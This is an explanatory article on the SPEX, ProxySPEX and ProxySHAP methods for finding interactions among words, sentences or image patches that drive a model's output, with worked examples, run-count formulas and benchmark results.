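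The label of a set of components is the sum of its members' labels, added in binary without carrying, so 01 and 10 give 11, and 01 and 01 give 00. These masks cannot distinguish two sets with the same label, because both sets have the same parity pattern on all 256 masks. When SPEX computes a small Fourier transform of the 256 outputs, it therefore gets 256 sums, called bins, each of which adds up the coefficients of all the sets with one label. Most of those coefficients are close to zero, so a bin may contain only one large coefficient, in which case the sum is roughly equal to it.

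For example, in an invented function of four words, the output rises by 1 if "never" and "fails" are both on or both off, and falls by 1 otherwise. The output also rises by 2 if "impress" is on and falls by 2 if it is off, and rises or falls by 0.5 in the same way for "acting". The nonzero Fourier coefficients are therefore 1 for the pair "never" and "fails", −2 for "impress" and −0.5 for "acting". The algorithm must infer these coefficients from the outputs alone.

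Let b = 2, and let the labels be 01 for "never", 10 for "fails", 11 for "impress" and 01 for "acting". The four masks give these outputs:

| Mask number | Words left on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | none | −1.5 |
| 01 | "never", "impress", "acting" | 1.5 |
| 10 | "fails", "impress" | 0.5 |
| 11 | "never", "fails", "acting" | −0.5 |

A bin's value is the average of the four outputs, after reversing the sign of each output whose mask number shares an odd number of 1s with the bin's number. Bin 01 is (−1.5 − 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = −0.5, the coefficient of "acting". Bin 11 is (−1.5 − 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5)/4 = −1. The pair and "impress" both have the label 11, so this bin contains the sum of their coefficients, 1 − 2 = −1. The other two bins are zero.

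### Finding which set is in a bin

A bin's value alone does not show which set produced it, or whether the bin contains one large coefficient or several. SPEX therefore runs the same masks again with some components flipped from on to off or off to on. A set's coefficient changes sign if the set contains an odd number of the flipped components, and otherwise stays the same.

In the noise-free version of *SPRIGHT*, the experimenter flips one component at a time. If a bin contains one large coefficient, the bin's value keeps the same magnitude and changes sign exactly when the flipped component belongs to that coefficient's set. The magnitude usually changes too if the bin contains several large coefficients.

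A second group of masks with new labels helps with such mixtures. Suppose the new labels are 01 for "never", 11 for "fails", 01 for "impress" and 10 for "acting". The pair now has the label 10 and shares a bin with "acting", while "impress" is alone in bin 01.

| Bin | No flip | "acting" flipped | "never" flipped | "fails" flipped | "impress" flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, bin 01 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
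| Group 1, bin 11 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −3 | 3 |
| Group 2, bin 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Group 2, bin 10, minus "acting" | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

In group 1, bin 01 changes sign only when "acting" is flipped, so it contains "acting" alone, with a coefficient of −0.5. The pair shares its bin with another large coefficient in both groups, so neither group identifies it directly. But the algorithm can now subtract the coefficient of "acting" from bin 10 in group 2. The remainder has a constant size of 1 and changes sign when either "never" or "fails" is flipped, which identifies the pair. Subtracting the pair's coefficient from bin 11 in group 1 then leaves −2, which changes sign only when "impress" is flipped. The pair's Banzhaf interaction is (−2)² × 1 = 4, the same as in the film review.

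This step-by-step subtraction is called peeling. Li and colleagues proved that with three groups it recovers all K large coefficients with high probability if each group has at least 0.41K bins, so 256 bins per group are enough for about 630 large coefficients. The proof assumes that the large coefficients belong to randomly chosen sets and that the algorithm can always recognise a bin with only one of them. Real interactions are not random in this way, so the theory informs SPEX's choice of three groups but does not guarantee that SPEX will recover every large coefficient.

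The example uses 40 runs, although four words have only 16 possible masks, so it saves nothing. The method saves runs when there are more components, but flipping them one at a time still takes many runs. For 1,000 components and three groups of 256 masks, it would take 3 × 256 × 1,001 = 768,768 runs.

### Error-correcting codes

Flipping many components at once gives more information per run. If a bin could contain only one component, ten flips would be enough to identify it among 1,000. The components are numbered in binary, and each flip reverses every component whose number has a 1 in a given digit, with a different digit for each flip. The ten flips then reveal the ten digits of the component's number. If the bin may contain a pair or a triple, ten flips are not enough, because different sets can produce the same signs.

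SPEX solves this problem with BCH codes, a standard family of error-correcting codes in digital communications. A BCH code adds check digits to a message, and each check digit records whether a certain part of the message contains an odd number of 1s. In SPEX, the message has one digit per component, which is 1 if the component is in the set. Each flip gives one check digit, because the sign changes exactly when the set contains an odd number of the flipped components. For 1,000 components, SPEX uses 55 flips.

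The decoder therefore receives the check digits but not the message. It fills in the message with zeros, as though the set were empty, and treats each member of the set as a transmission error to correct. Each sign reversed by other coefficients in the bin also counts as an error. SPEX uses a code that corrects up to t = 5 errors, so decoding is certain to succeed if the number of members plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. This guarantee allows up to three wrong signs out of 55 for a pair, but none for a set of five.

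To decode, the Berlekamp-Massey algorithm uses the check digits to construct a polynomial whose roots mark the positions of the errors, and another routine finds the roots. This avoids searching through more than eight trillion sets of up to five components.

Treating each sign as either plus or minus wastes information, because a value close to zero could easily have had the other sign. SPEX therefore also tries several likely versions of the sign pattern, changing the least certain signs first, and keeps the most likely one that decodes. It then checks that the decoded set has the same label as the bin it came from. A random wrong set would pass this check about 1 time in 256.

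To estimate the coefficient, SPEX reverses the sign changes that the set should have produced and averages the bin's values over all the flips. The other coefficients in the bin have different sign patterns, so they partly cancel out. SPEX then averages the estimates from the groups in which it found the set, subtracts the result from the matching bin in each of the three groups, and tries again to decode the changed bins. This exchange of estimates, called message passing, ends when no bin yields another set. The coefficients found make up the surrogate.

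### Model runs and computing time

The approximate number of model runs is

C · 2^b · t · log₂ n,

where C is the number of groups, 2^b the number of bins in each, and t the number of errors the code can correct. Kang and colleagues used C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5. The formula then gives 3 × 256 × 5 × 6.64 ≈ 25,500 runs for 100 components and 3 × 256 × 5 × 9.97 ≈ 38,300 for 1,000. The real numbers are higher because BCH codes come only in certain lengths and because each group also needs a set of masks without flips.

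| Components | Formula | Runs used with b = 8 | Runs used with b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 25,500 | 31,488 | 1,968 |
| 1,000 | about 38,300 | 43,008 | 2,688 |

Ten times as many components therefore require only about a third more runs. The number of bins matters much more, since increasing b by 1 doubles the runs. Lowering b reduces the runs but puts more large coefficients in the same bin. Butler and colleagues later found SPEX weak at small budgets.

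SPEX fixes all its masks in advance, so a user can run them in parallel, but it cannot use early outputs to choose later masks. Kang and colleagues suggest that choosing masks adaptively might reduce the number of runs.

Apart from the model runs, the computing time is Õ(sdn), where s is the number of large coefficients, d is their highest order, and the tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted. Enumerating every interaction up to that order takes time at least on the order of n^d. For n = 1,000, d = 5 and s = 100, the first expression is 500,000 and the second is 10^15. These figures describe growth rates rather than seconds, but the measured times are consistent with them. On film reviews, SPEX's running time hardly changed with length, while methods that list every interaction slowed so steeply that Kang and colleagues could run them only on short inputs.

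### Accuracy on film reviews and questions

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. Sentiment consists of 160 film reviews of 8 to 2,047 words, divided by length into eight groups of 20. The components are words, and the model is DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify reviews. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the components are the sentences of those articles. DROP asks questions that require counting, adding or sorting facts in a passage, and the components are the passage's words. The model for both HotpotQA and DROP is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, tested on 100 examples from each.

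DistilBERT's output is the logit for a positive review. For the two question tasks, f measures how likely the model is to produce its original answer when part of the text is missing, so the explanation is of the answer the model gave, whether or not it was correct.

The table below gives the average R² on 10,000 random test masks per input for some of the lengths. The single-score column shows the better result from LIME and the Banzhaf values. LIME fits a linear surrogate, giving more weight to masks close to the full input. The Faith-Banzhaf column shows the result for the highest order that Kang and colleagues could compute.

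| Task and length | SPEX | Best single-score method | Faith-Banzhaf (order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 (4) |
| Sentiment, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 (2) |
| Sentiment, 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | – |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 (4) |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 (3) |
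| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 (2) |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 (2) |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | – |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | – |

SPEX beats the single-score methods in every row. On reviews too long for Faith-Banzhaf, its lead shrinks from 0.21 at 64 to 127 words to 0.12 at more than 1,000. Kang and colleagues show slightly smaller leads on their conference poster, from 0.19 down to 0.09. The smallest lead, 0.04, is on DROP passages of 256 to 511 words.

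For short inputs, listing all interactions up to order 2, 3 or 4 is about as accurate as SPEX, and slightly more accurate on two of the HotpotQA groups. When n and the order are small, Kang and colleagues suggest skipping the decoding and fitting all the low-order Fourier coefficients by LASSO, a regression that sets most of them to zero. They found that this usually gives a higher R² than the regressions behind the Faith indices. The case for SPEX therefore rests on longer inputs, where these tests compared it only with methods that don't include interactions.

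The surrogates are also small, with an average of 82 coefficients for reviews of more than 1,000 words, yet they predicted the outputs better than methods that score every word. Those coefficients account for 71 per cent of the variance, which supports the sparsity assumption for film reviews. The support is weaker for DROP, where SPEX leaves between a third and a half of the variance unexplained. The unexplained part could come from thousands of tiny interactions or from some large ones that the decoder missed, and R² alone is not enough to tell which.

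### Removing the most influential words

A surrogate should also predict which parts of the text matter most to the answer. In the removal test, Kang and colleagues used each method's surrogate to choose the r components whose joint removal should change the output most. They then removed those components and measured the change as a share of the original output. Interactions matter here because the components with the highest individual scores may not be the best group to remove.

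On inputs with 32 to 63 components, SPEX did better on average than every other method on DROP and HotpotQA, and about as well as the second-order indices on Sentiment. On inputs with 64 to 127 components, it did better on average than the single-score methods on all three tasks.

The size of the changes differs greatly between tasks. According to plots on the poster by Kang and colleagues, removing three to seven words changed the sentiment logit by roughly 80 to 220 per cent of its original value, which is often enough to reverse the predicted sentiment. On DROP and HotpotQA, the change was only about 0.3 to 1.4 per cent. SPEX also outperformed the other methods on these question-answering tasks, but none of the methods found a small group of words or sentences that strongly affected the output.

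### Recovering the sentences that people marked

HotpotQA's human annotations allow a check that does not depend on predicting outputs. For each question, annotators marked the sentences a reader needs to answer it, at most three in the examples used. Kang and colleagues took each method's ten strongest interactions and averaged the share of sentences in each interaction that the annotators had marked. An interaction of three sentences scores 2/3 if two of them are marked.

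At 1,344, 5,376 and 21,504 model runs, SPEX outscored the better of third-order Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap by 8.8, 9.2 and 6.2 percentage points, respectively. SPEX also came close to its best score with few runs, while the other two needed many more to approach it.

All the scores were about 30 per cent or lower. Choosing sentences at random would give about 8 to 13 per cent if two or three out of 24 were marked, so SPEX is well above chance. A perfect score is impossible, because two marked sentences form only three different sets, and the other seven interactions in the top ten must include unmarked sentences. Even so, most of the sentences in the strongest interactions were ones the annotators had not marked as necessary. SPEX may have picked the wrong sentences, or Llama may use sentences that a person does not need.

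One example shows the kind of interaction the test is meant to detect. The question asks which day of the week a magazine comes out, and identifies the magazine only as the one that nominated the actor George Rainsford for an award in 2017. One article names the award, and another says that the magazine with that name goes on sale every Tuesday, so answering the question requires both. Among 128 sentences, the strongest third-order interaction that SPEX found consisted of exactly the three that the annotators had marked. The researchers selected this example, and the average score shows that most cases are less clear.

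### An altered trolley problem

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In the classic trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and pulling a lever would divert it. In their altered version, the trolley is heading away from the five people, and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. The model had to say whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true or false. The statement is plainly true, but the model answered false 92.1 per cent of the time.

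Kang and colleagues masked words of the puzzle and recorded the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False". SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a strong negative interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", and "pulling" and "lever". Those words are typical of the original trolley problem, and Kang and colleagues conclude that the model may have overfitted to it.

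Butler and colleagues later tested the two explanations by changing the text. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This is stronger evidence than a surrogate's fit, because the researchers changed the words SPEX had singled out and the behaviour changed as predicted. To show that the four words act together, they would also have to replace only "pulling" and "lever", since changing those two might have the same effect.

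Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did almost as badly on the puzzle, with 11.8 per cent correct in 1,000 attempts, but for different reasons. SPEX found negative effects for many words in the last sentence, which warns about the muscle strain, and an interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". Removing that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8 per cent, although the warning is a further reason not to pull the lever. For GPT-4o mini, SHAP had indicated that the same sentence helped. Both cases illustrate how SPEX can help diagnose an error, but they concern a single puzzle and can't be used to estimate how often it succeeds.

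### A dog and a basketball

The components can also be patches of an image. Kang and colleagues divided a photograph into a grid of 48 patches and switched patches off by blurring them. They prompted LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that takes both images and text, to describe what the image showed, and its response was that a dog was playing with a basketball. The value function was the log-probability of that response.

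SHAP gave high scores to the patches with the dog and to those with the ball. SPEX also found positive interactions between the dog patches and the ball patches, consistent with a reply about a dog playing with a ball. Patches showing different parts of the dog had negative interactions, because one part is often enough to recognise the animal. Like the puzzle, this example covers only one input.

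With b = 8, an input of this size takes 27,648 model runs. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too many when each run is slow or expensive.

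## ProxySPEX: using decision trees to cut the number of model runs

SPEX treats every set of up to five components as equally plausible, so its masks have to distinguish all of them. Butler and colleagues, who had all worked on SPEX, released ProxySPEX in May 2025 and presented it at the NeurIPS conference that December. ProxySPEX needs roughly a tenth as many runs because it also assumes that real models have a hierarchy: when a set of components has a large Fourier coefficient, some of its subsets do too. A search can then start with single words and build up to larger sets, as standard algorithms for growing decision trees do.

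### How hierarchical the large coefficients are

To measure hierarchy, Butler and colleagues take the k sets with the largest Fourier coefficients, F_k. From each set they remove one member at a time and record how often the smaller set is also in F_k. The average over all k sets is the direct subset rate:

DSR(f, k) = (1/k) Σ over S in F_k of (1/|S|) Σ over i in S of 1{S without i is in F_k},

where 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The empty set counts as 1.

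In the paper's example, the four largest coefficients belong to ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The empty set scores 1. The sets {1} and {2} also score 1, because removing their only member leaves the empty set, which is among the four. The set {1, 3} scores 1/2, because removing 3 leaves {1}, which is among the four, but removing 1 leaves {3}, which is not. The rate is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/4 = 7/8.

They measured the rate on 20 inputs from each of two tasks, classifying sentiment in film reviews and matching images with captions. It was above 80 per cent for every k they tried. They also measured the staircase rate, which is the share of sets that can be built up one member at a time with every intermediate set on the list. It was close to 100 per cent. The strong hierarchy rate, which is the share of sets whose subsets are all on the list, fell somewhat as k grew. In the example with four sets, the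 staircase rate would be 100 per cent because {1, 3} can be built up through {1}, and the strong hierarchy rate would be 75 per cent because the subset {3} is missing.

The coefficients came from SPEX, which decodes each set separately and does not assume hierarchy, so the method did not impose the pattern. However, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX until its surrogate reached an R² above 0.9, which leaves up to a tenth of the variance unexplained. That variance could come from sets that break the pattern because their subsets all have small coefficients. SPEX is also more likely to miss large sets than small ones, because its code tolerates fewer wrong signs for them. The measurements exclude question-answering tasks, where SPEX had explained only about half to two thirds of the variance for longer inputs, so nobody knows how hierarchical the remaining variance is.

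The rate can also be high when none of the pairs is hierarchical, because single components always score 1 if the empty set is on the list. Suppose the list has 100 sets: the empty set, 80 single words, and 19 pairs made up entirely of other words. The pairs all score 0, but the rate is still 81 per cent.

Fourier coefficients can form a hierarchy even when the smaller sets have no effect of their own. An AND of three components has only one nonzero Möbius coefficient, that of the triple, but all eight subsets of the triple have a Fourier coefficient of 1/8 or −1/8, which is a perfect hierarchy. This helps ProxySPEX, because a tree can find such a triple through its smaller subsets.

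### Fitting trees to random masks

ProxySPEX first runs the model on random masks in which each component has a 50% chance of being on. Unlike SPEX, it doesn't need specially designed masks, so a user can choose any number of runs or reuse masks already run for another purpose, as Butler and colleagues did for training images.

The second step fits decision trees to the recorded outputs. A tree predicts the output through a series of checks, each on whether one component is on, until it reaches a leaf that holds a number. The algorithm grows the tree greedily, adding at each point the check that most reduces the prediction error right away. A tree can represent an interaction because later checks depend on the results of earlier ones. For example, it may check "fails" only when "never" is on.

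One tree is a crude predictor, so ProxySPEX uses gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many trees. Each new tree is fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, and only 1 or 10 per cent of its prediction is added to the total. Butler and colleagues try 500, 1,000 or 5,000 trees, with depth limited to 3, limited to 5 or unlimited. They choose among the 18 combinations of these settings by five-fold cross-validation, which fits the trees five times, each time to four fifths of the data, and tests them on the remaining fifth. This takes 90 fits but no further runs of the model.

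Butler and colleagues also tried LASSO, a neural network and a random forest, which averages many separately grown trees, as surrogates. Boosted trees predicted better than all three on film reviews and on a synthetic function with a complete hierarchy. Butler and colleagues attribute the advantage over random forests to the function being a sum of several hierarchies. Boosting can model one part of the sum in one tree and another part in the next, whereas each tree in a random forest has to model the whole sum.

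### From a tree to Fourier coefficients

Thousands of trees are no easier to interpret than the original network, so ProxySPEX converts them into Fourier coefficients. *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2024) used the same conversion algorithm to compute SHAP values quickly.

Suppose a tree first asks about component i. Call its prediction function f_off in the branch where i is off and f_on in the branch where i is on. The whole tree is then

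f̂ = (f_off + f_on)/2 + p_i (f_off − f_on)/2,

where p_i is +1 if i is off and −1 if it is on. This gives a rule for combining the coefficients of the two branches. For every set S that has a coefficient in either branch, the new coefficient of S is half the sum of the two old ones. The coefficient of S with i added is half the difference, "off" minus "on". A leaf has a single coefficient, its own value, which belongs to the empty set. Starting at the leaves and working upwards gives the exact coefficients of the tree.

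In the earlier film review example, the model outputs 0 when "never" and "fails" are both off, −1 when only one is on, and 2 when both are on. A tree with two splits might use "never" for the first. If "never" is off, the tree predicts −0.5, the average of 0 and −1. If "never" is on, the tree then splits on "fails", predicting −1 if "fails" is off and 2 if it is on.

| Part of the tree | Empty set | "never" | "fails" | Pair |
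|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf for "never" off | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Split on "fails", with "never" on | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Whole tree | 0 | −0.5 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| True function | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, 0.5 is half the sum of −1 and 2, and −1.5 is half of (−1 − 2). The third row combines the first two in the same way. The coefficient for "fails" is half the sum of 0 and −1.5, which is −0.75, and the coefficient for the pair is half of 0 − (−1.5), which is 0.75. The tree captures the interaction but underestimates it, because it doesn't split on "fails" when "never" is off. A third split in that branch, or later trees fitted to the remaining errors, would bring the pair's coefficient to 1.

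The conversion is linear, so we can add up the coefficients of all the trees. A set can only have a nonzero coefficient if some tree splits on all its members along a single path from root to leaf. Trees of depth d therefore contain no interactions above order d, and Gorji and colleagues put the number of nonzero coefficients for T trees at no more than the order of T·4^d. For 1,000 trees of depth 5, that is about a million.

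Most of these coefficients are tiny. On film reviews and captioned images, Butler and colleagues found that the 200 or so largest predicted the model's outputs about as well as the full set. ProxySPEX keeps only the largest and can then re-estimate them with a regression on the recorded outputs, a step Butler and colleagues include only if it lowers the cross-validation error. The regression uses one parity pattern per retained set. With about 200 unknowns and thousands of runs, it is easy to solve, unlike a regression on every possible interaction.

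The public version of ProxySPEX in shapiq differs slightly. It keeps the largest coefficients until they account for 95 per cent of the sum of squares, excluding the empty set. It then always re-estimates them with ridge regression, except in trivial cases, which shrinks them towards zero. Repeating the experiments with this version may therefore give slightly different scores.

Thies and colleagues object that the conversion time grows exponentially with tree depth, which forces ProxySPEX to drop too many coefficients. They also point out that ProxySPEX returns the trees' interactions, which match the model's only if the trees predict the model well. Their later method, ProxySHAP, had lower errors across 54 datasets.

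### Choosing which components to remove

Once the surrogate is a short list of coefficients, researchers can search it for the r components whose joint removal should change the output most. Trying every group would take too long, since there are about 308 trillion ways to choose seven words from 400. Butler and colleagues instead turn the search into an integer linear program, a type of problem that has good solvers.

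They first convert the Fourier coefficients into Möbius coefficients, so that the surrogate becomes a sum of products. Let x_i be 1 if component i stays on and 0 if it is removed, and let m(R) be the Möbius coefficient of the set R. The prediction is then the sum of m(R) times the product of the x_i in R. Products are not linear, so each one is replaced by a new variable y_R that is either 0 or 1, with constraints that force it to equal the product:

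- y_R ≤ y_Q for every subset Q of R, so a set can count as on only if all its subsets do.
- Σ over i in R of y_{i} < |R| + y_R, so a set must count as on if all its members are.

A final constraint requires that exactly n − r components be kept. The solver finds the largest and smallest possible predictions, and the answer is whichever is further from the prediction for the full input.

For example, suppose the word "impress" is added to the pair from the review, and the Möbius coefficients are −1 for "never", −1 for "fails", 4 for the pair and 0.5 for "impress". The full prediction is 2.5. A linear surrogate fitted to all eight masks gives "never" and "fails" a weight of 1 each and "impress" a weight of 0.5, so it would remove "never" and "fails". This lowers the prediction to 0.5, a change of 2. The integer program removes "impress" and one of the other two words. Only the remaining word's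 coefficient of −1 is left, so the prediction falls to −1, a change of 3.5.

The program stays small because the surrogate is sparse. For example, a surrogate with 200 sets of up to five components needs at most 6,400 variables, because each set has at most 32 subsets. Butler and colleagues report that solving the program takes negligible time compared with running the model and fitting the trees.

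### Accuracy at different budgets

The ProxySPEX experiments cover four tasks. Three are the tasks from the SPEX experiments: 20 film reviews of 256 to 512 words (Sentiment), 50 passages of the same length with questions about them (DROP), and 50 questions with 64 to 128 sentences of source text (HotpotQA). The fourth, MS-COCO, has 50 photographs with captions. Its components are the 48 patches of each photograph and the words of its caption, for a total of 60 to 85. The model for this task is CLIP, which scores how well an image and a text match.

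The number of runs was α·n·log₂(n), with α equal to 2, 4, 6 or 8. This rule of thumb comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If the number of large coefficients is proportional to n, and there are about n^d candidate interactions of order up to d, the theory suggests a number of runs proportional to n·log(n). Butler and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not strictly apply here.

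The table applies the rule to inputs of 100 and 400 components. It also shows how much higher R² was for ProxySPEX than for LASSO, which here gives each component one score.

| α | Runs, n = 100 | Runs, n = 400 | Sentiment | DROP | HotpotQA | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,329 | 6,915 | +28% | +14% | +11% | +4% |
| 4 | 2,658 | 13,830 | +31% | +16% | +16% | +14% |
| 6 | 3,986 | 20,745 | +31% | +18% | +21% | +18% |
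| 8 | 5,315 | 27,660 | +31% | +19% | +26% | +20% |

Averaged over the four tasks, the gain rises from 14 per cent at the smallest budget to 24 per cent at the largest. LASSO soon stops improving because it cannot represent interactions, while ProxySPEX keeps finding them as the data grows. On Sentiment, however, the gain hardly changes after α = 2. On MS-COCO at the smallest budget, about 700 to 1,100 runs, ProxySPEX is barely better than LASSO.

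SPEX did much worse at these budgets and caught up with LASSO only at the larger ones. With the settings Kang and colleagues used for 100 components, 5,315 runs allow only 32 bins per group instead of 256.

The comparison with LASSO shows that interactions matter, but it doesn't show that trees are the best way to find them. A LASSO with a term for every pair would be a harder test. It would have at most 3,655 unknowns for the captioned images, which is manageable. Kang and colleagues had recommended this kind of regression for small inputs. Butler and colleagues left out SHAP-IQ and other methods that list every interaction because they considered these methods too slow at this size.

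The paper is also unclear about which language model produced the results for two of the tasks. The main text lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for HotpotQA and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for DROP. The appendix lists Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with its weights rounded to 8 bits, for HotpotQA and "the same model" for DROP. The SPEX experiments used the 3B model on both tasks, so the appendix may well be right. If it is, the largest language model in these input tests had about 3 billion parameters, not 8 billion.

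### Runs and time saved compared with SPEX

The claim of a tenfold saving comes from two tasks, Sentiment and MS-COCO. For each task, Butler and colleagues compared how many runs SPEX and ProxySPEX needed to reach three levels of R². SPEX needed 8.6 to 12.8 times as many runs as ProxySPEX on Sentiment and 6.7 to 9.0 times as many on MS-COCO. The models used for these tasks are small, and neither generates text. There is no such figure for the Llama models, although saving runs matters most for models like these.

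Butler and colleagues measured a smaller saving in time, with speed-ups of 2.7 to 3.7 times on Sentiment and 5.3 to 6.9 times on MS-COCO. Fitting the trees takes longer than decoding in SPEX, and DistilBERT is so fast that the fitting cancels out much of the gain. With a slower model, the runs take up more of the total time, so the speed-up should come closer to the saving in runs.

### Removing words and estimating Shapley values

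In the removal test, each method used 8·n·log₂(n) runs to choose which components to remove. ProxySPEX chose more influential groups than LASSO on all four tasks, while SPEX did so only on Sentiment. Butler and colleagues attribute SPEX's weaker results to too few masks, but the DROP passages are as long as the Sentiment reviews and therefore had the same budget. The number of runs SPEX needs therefore depends on the task as well as the input length. In earlier tests, SPEX also outperformed single-score methods on DROP and HotpotQA, but those results do not carry over to smaller budgets.

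Removing three to seven components changed the output by roughly 80 to 120 per cent on Sentiment and 20 to 35 per cent on MS-COCO, according to plots on the conference poster by Butler and colleagues.

The same surrogate also gives Shapley values. The value of component i is

−2 Σ over sets S that contain i and have an odd number of members of F(S)/|S|.

In the review, "never" has a Fourier coefficient of −0.5. The only other set containing it is a pair, which the formula leaves out, so the Shapley value of "never" is −2 × −0.5 = 1. Averaging over both orders gives the same value.

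On the poster, Butler and colleagues compare ProxySPEX with KernelSHAP at very small budgets, with α between 0.25 and 1, or about 860 to 3,460 runs for a 400-word review. ProxySPEX found more of the ten components with the highest Shapley values on both Sentiment and MS-COCO, though both methods mostly found only 40 to 70 per cent of them. The Shapley values used as the reference must be estimates, because computing exact values for 60 components would take more than 10^18 runs. Still, the result suggests that modelling interactions can help someone who only wants one score per word.

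### Interactions that trees cannot find

Greedy trees are known to struggle with interactions between words that have no effect individually. In a perfectly balanced double negative, for example, the output is 1 when "never" and "fails" are both on or both off, and −1 when only one is on. The pair is then the only set with a nonzero Fourier coefficient. If a tree splits on "never", the average output stays 0 in both branches, so the prediction error does not fall. The same is true of splitting on "fails" or on a word that has no effect. The algorithm therefore has no basis for choosing the right words, even though splitting on one and then the other would predict the output exactly.

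In the original example, by contrast, "never" has a coefficient of −0.5, so splitting on it reduces the variance from 1.5 to 1.25. This small reduction is enough for the algorithm to split on "never", after which it can easily detect the interaction with "fails".

Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, worked out which functions cause this problem. They assume that only a few inputs matter and that each input is on or off with equal probability, which is also how ProxySPEX draws its masks. The problem arises when a function lacks the merged staircase property. A function has this property if the sets with nonzero Fourier coefficients can be ordered so that each set adds at most one component that has not appeared before. The number of samples greedy trees need grows exponentially with the number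 of inputs for functions without the property, but only logarithmically for functions with it, unless coefficients happen to cancel exactly. The exponential growth also applies to random forests and other ensembles of greedily grown trees.

This condition is weaker than the hierarchy that Butler and colleagues measured. With each x equal to +1 or −1, the function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ contains a triple but none of its direct subsets, which are the pairs. Trees can still learn the function because the first two terms lead them to split on x₁ and x₂, after which they only need to split on x₃ to capture the triple.

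The size of the lower-order terms' coefficients also matters. Tan and colleagues show that if the coefficient of x₁ in this function is c instead of 1, trees need at least on the order of 1/c² samples, which is on the order of 10,000 for c = 0.01. So with few samples, trees can miss an interaction even when all the subsets it needs are present, if those subsets have small coefficients.

Butler and colleagues tested the worst case in a simulation called Synthetic Peak. The function is a sum of ten parity patterns, each on a random set of five components, with no lower-order terms. The boosted trees did badly, although they had done best on a companion function that also included every subset of the ten sets. A tree gains nothing from a five-way parity until it has split on four of the five components, and the earlier splits don't help it find them. If it chose four components out of 100 at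 random, the chance that all four belonged to a particular set of five would be about 1 in 784,000.

SPEX does not have this weakness, because its decoder identifies a set from sign changes without using any of the set's subsets. With only ten large coefficients, its bins would rarely contain more than one. SPEX may therefore be the better choice for a model that might have interactions of this kind, even though it needs more runs. The only sign that ProxySPEX has missed such an interaction is a low R² on unseen masks, and missing a parity that accounts for only a few per cent of the variance would hardly lower R².

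## ProxySHAP and the 54-dataset accuracy comparison of 2026

A surrogate can predict a model's outputs well and still get its interactions wrong. For example, the small tree fitted to the film review predicts −0.5 whenever "never" is off, −1 when "never" is on alone, and 2 when "never" and "fails" are both on. Its R² on the four masks is 0.92, but it gives a Banzhaf interaction of 3 for the pair instead of the true value of 4.

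Measuring errors of this kind requires models whose true interactions are known. Thies and colleagues introduced ProxySHAP in May 2026 and compared methods on such models in a benchmark of 54 datasets. Like ProxySPEX, ProxySHAP fits boosted trees to a model's outputs under random masks. It then computes the interactions directly from the leaves, without converting the trees to Fourier coefficients, and can add an estimate of what the trees missed.

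### Reading interactions from the leaves

A mask reaches a leaf only if certain components are on and certain others are off. The tree's output is therefore a sum over leaves, where each leaf contributes its prediction c if the mask reaches it and 0 otherwise. The Shapley or Banzhaf interaction index of a sum is the sum of its terms' indices, so each leaf can be handled separately.

For a set T and a leaf whose path checks every member of T, let u be the number of members that must be off. Among the other components on the path, let a be the number that must be on and b the number that must be off. The leaf then contributes

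- (−1)^u · c / 2^(a+b) to the Banzhaf interaction of T, and
- (−1)^u · c · a! b! / (a+b+1)! to the Shapley interaction of T.

A leaf whose path leaves out any member of T contributes nothing.

The formula follows from the definition of an interaction as a signed sum of outputs. Only one on/off state of T's members leads to the leaf, so only one term of the sum is nonzero, and it has a minus sign if u is odd. The remaining factor is the total weight of the states in which the other components also lead to the leaf. For the Banzhaf index, each of the a + b other components has a one-in-two chance of being in the right state. For the Shapley index, the factor is the chance that, in a random order, all the components that must be on come before T and those that must be off come after it.

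The film review tree has three leaves, and here the two indices give the same results:

| Leaf | Prediction | "never" | "fails" | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "never" off | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| "never" on, "fails" off | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both on | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total for the tree | | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| True function | | 1 | 1 | 4 |

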